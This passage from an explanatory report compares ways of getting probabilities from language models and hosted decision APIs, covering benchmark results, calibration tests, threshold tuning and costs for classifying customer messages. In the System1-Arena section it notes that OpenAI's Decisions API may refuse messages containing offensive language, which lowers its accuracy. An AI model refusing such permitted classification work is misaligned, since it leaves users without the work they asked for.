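OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the model behind the service as GPT-6 Luna focused on questions with bounded answers. The description doesn't make clear whether the probability comes from answer tokens, as a yes-score does, or from a component trained for the purpose. This matters because a yes-score from GPT-6 Luna would probably share the overconfidence of other post-trained models. The shop could check by scoring the same 200 messages through both interfaces. If the two sets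 of log-odds nearly matched, the API would probably be using answer tokens.

These interfaces differ little in price for yes/no questions. The Decisions API costs $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6 Luna costs the same for input, plus $0.50 per million output tokens, but a yes/no answer needs only one or two output tokens. Speed is a stronger reason to choose the Decisions API. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a typical request took 140 milliseconds through the Decisions API and 1,276 through GPT-6 Luna, although Luna was writing about 40 tokens of JSON each time.

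Jev's versions have dated names, such as jev-1.13-20260917, which the shop should record with every score.

### System1-Arena

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, from October 2026, is the largest comparison of these methods. It has 92,125 questions in 105 tasks, drawn from 268 public sources. The researchers tested 30 models. They prompted seven closed models to state their probabilities, read the probabilities of 13 open models from the answer tokens, and used ten decision models that output probabilities directly.

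The table shows results for ten of the models on the 78,362 questions that do not involve an agent's actions. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes/no question it is twice the Brier score defined earlier. For comparison, the column "If always certain" shows twice the share of wrong answers, which is roughly what a model would score if it put all its probability on its chosen option every time.

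| Model | Source of the probability | Accuracy | Brier score | If always certain | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Stated | 81.1% | 0.232 | 0.378 | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated | 80.1% | 0.282 | 0.398 | $15.05 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Stated | 77.4% | 0.340 | 0.452 | $2.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Answer tokens | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.522 | 142 GPU-seconds |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Decision model | 73.0% | 0.343 | 0.540 | 316 GPU-seconds |
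| Jev | Decision model | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.548 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stated | 71.2% | 0.461 | 0.576 | $0.14 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Decision model | 70.9% | 0.369 | 0.582 | $0.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Answer tokens | 70.2% | 0.391 | 0.596 | 142 GPU-seconds |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Decision model | 68.6% | 0.424 | 0.628 | $0.11 |

Jev and GPT-6 Luna are about equally accurate, but Jev has a much better Brier score and costs about a third as much. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best accuracy and Brier score, but costs about 200 times as much as Jev. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra generated reasoning before giving their probabilities because users can't turn reasoning off for either model.

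Gemma 4 31B is the most accurate open model, but its Brier score is only a little better than it would be if the model always gave its chosen option a probability of 1. It gave that option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions. Qwen3.8-27B is less accurate but has a clearly better Brier score, and its probabilities also come from answer tokens. So token probabilities are not always poor, and the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of method.

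Each group of models used only one method, so the benchmark can't show which method is best for a given model. The closest comparison is between decision models and the language models they were built from. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B improved on Qwen3.8-27B by 2.9 percentage points in accuracy and 0.048 in Brier score. Microsoft-Decision-1 improved on Qwen3.5-9B by 5.6 points and 0.091. A smaller model, CLM-v0.1-8B, did worse than its original on both measures, so training a model for decisions does not always improve it.

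OpenAI's Decisions API had a better Brier score than GPT-6 Luna's stated probabilities, by 0.037, but its accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Most of that drop came from subjective judgments, where the API got 38.3% right and GPT-6 Luna got 69.0%. The only other group where the API lost more than three points was safety and moderation. Both groups include offensive material, and the benchmark counts refused and failed requests as wrong, so refusals may partly explain the drop. A shop whose customers swear in their messages should check how often the API refuses them.

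### Whether the probabilities hold on new data

TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated. In the launch post, Almeida explains the word as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes good ranking. A model could meet that standard and still be right only 60% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9.

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no such service can promise calibration to every customer. Suppose two companies define spam in the same way but receive different mail. Of the emails that Jev scores at 0.70, 70% might be spam at one company and 40% at the other. Jev gives the same email the same score for both, so the score can't match the frequency at both. The argument is sound, but the title overstates it, because Jev may well be calibrated for a particular company. That company needs labeled emails to find out.

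Jev's scores were too high in two tests. In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) had Jev judge whether search results were relevant to a query and compared its probabilities with human assessors' labels. Only 66% of the query-result pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. Lin describes this as mostly an error of scale. A two-parameter correction, fitted on 2,257 pairs from an earlier test collection, removed much of the error and carried over to the later collection. After the correction, Jev had a lower Brier score than the four older ranking models in the comparison, mainly because it separated relevant from irrelevant results better.

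Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, asked Jev to choose each message's topic from 77 options. When Jev gave its chosen topic a probability of 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time. When it gave 0.6 to 0.7, it was right only 44% of the time. Fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. Islam works for a software company. The dataset is public, so others can repeat the test, which cost $0.094 in API calls.

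These results are for the score and choice types, so they don't establish how well calibrated Jev's yes/no answers are. But they are consistent with the tests of ordinary language models, and the same remedy helped.

### Default and tuned thresholds

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) tested six decision models as judges of an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. The test used 100 traces, which are logs of the agent's conversations and actions. People had labelled each trace as a pass or a failure, and a missed booking was one example of a failure. Each model returned the probability that a trace contained a failure.

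The services treat a score of 0.50 or more as a yes by default. Husain and Saha compared this threshold with the one that gave each model its highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They also set a minimum of 80% for both precision and recall, as a developer might for automatic alerts.

Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API could each meet both minimums at some threshold. The Decisions API separated failures from passing traces best. Jev, Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash could not meet both minimums at any threshold. Tuning helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped the three qualifying models, but not enough to reach the minimums.

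The order of the models differs from System1-Arena, where Jev was four points more accurate than OpenAI's API overall, so it is worth testing several services on one's own data. With 100 traces, though, small differences are weak evidence. If 50 of them contained failures and a model caught 40, its recall would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. A model that scored just below the minimum could have a true recall above it, and vice versa.

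Husain and Saha recommend choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which here means picking it on 80 traces at a time and testing it on the other 20. They recommend calibration as a separate step for users who want to read the scores as estimates of confidence. The shop can use a threshold tuned for F1 to decide which messages to flag, but not to estimate how likely a flagged message is to be a complaint.

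### Choosing a method

The best choice depends first on whether the shop has labelled messages. If it has a few hundred, it can score them with two or three methods and fit Platt scaling to the one with the highest AUC. If it has none, a decision model is a reasonable start, since Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 had better Brier scores than the cheap chat models, but the shop should not treat the model's probabilities as accurate. Running a reasoning model several times is worth the money only if the cheaper methods rank the difficult messages badly.

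The costs below are for 10,000 messages at the average prices per request in System1-Arena. Short customer messages would probably cost less.

| Method | Access needed | Approximate cost | Distinct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-score from answer tokens | Log probabilities | Under $1.50 with GPT-6 Luna | Many, but crowded near 0 and 1 |
| Stated probability | Any model that writes text | $1.43 with GPT-6 Luna, $104 with Claude Opus 5.5 | About six in a typical model |
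| 20 repeated answers, no reasoning | Any model that can answer without reasoning | Up to $29 with GPT-6 Luna | 21 at most |
| 20 reasoning runs | Any reasoning model | About $3,000 with GPT-6 Astra | 21 at most |
| Hosted decision model | An account with the provider | $0.52 with Jev, $1.11 with OpenAI's API | Many, though some may be exactly 0 or 1 |
| Decision model on the shop's own hardware | A suitable graphics card | About 53 minutes of computing with Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Many |
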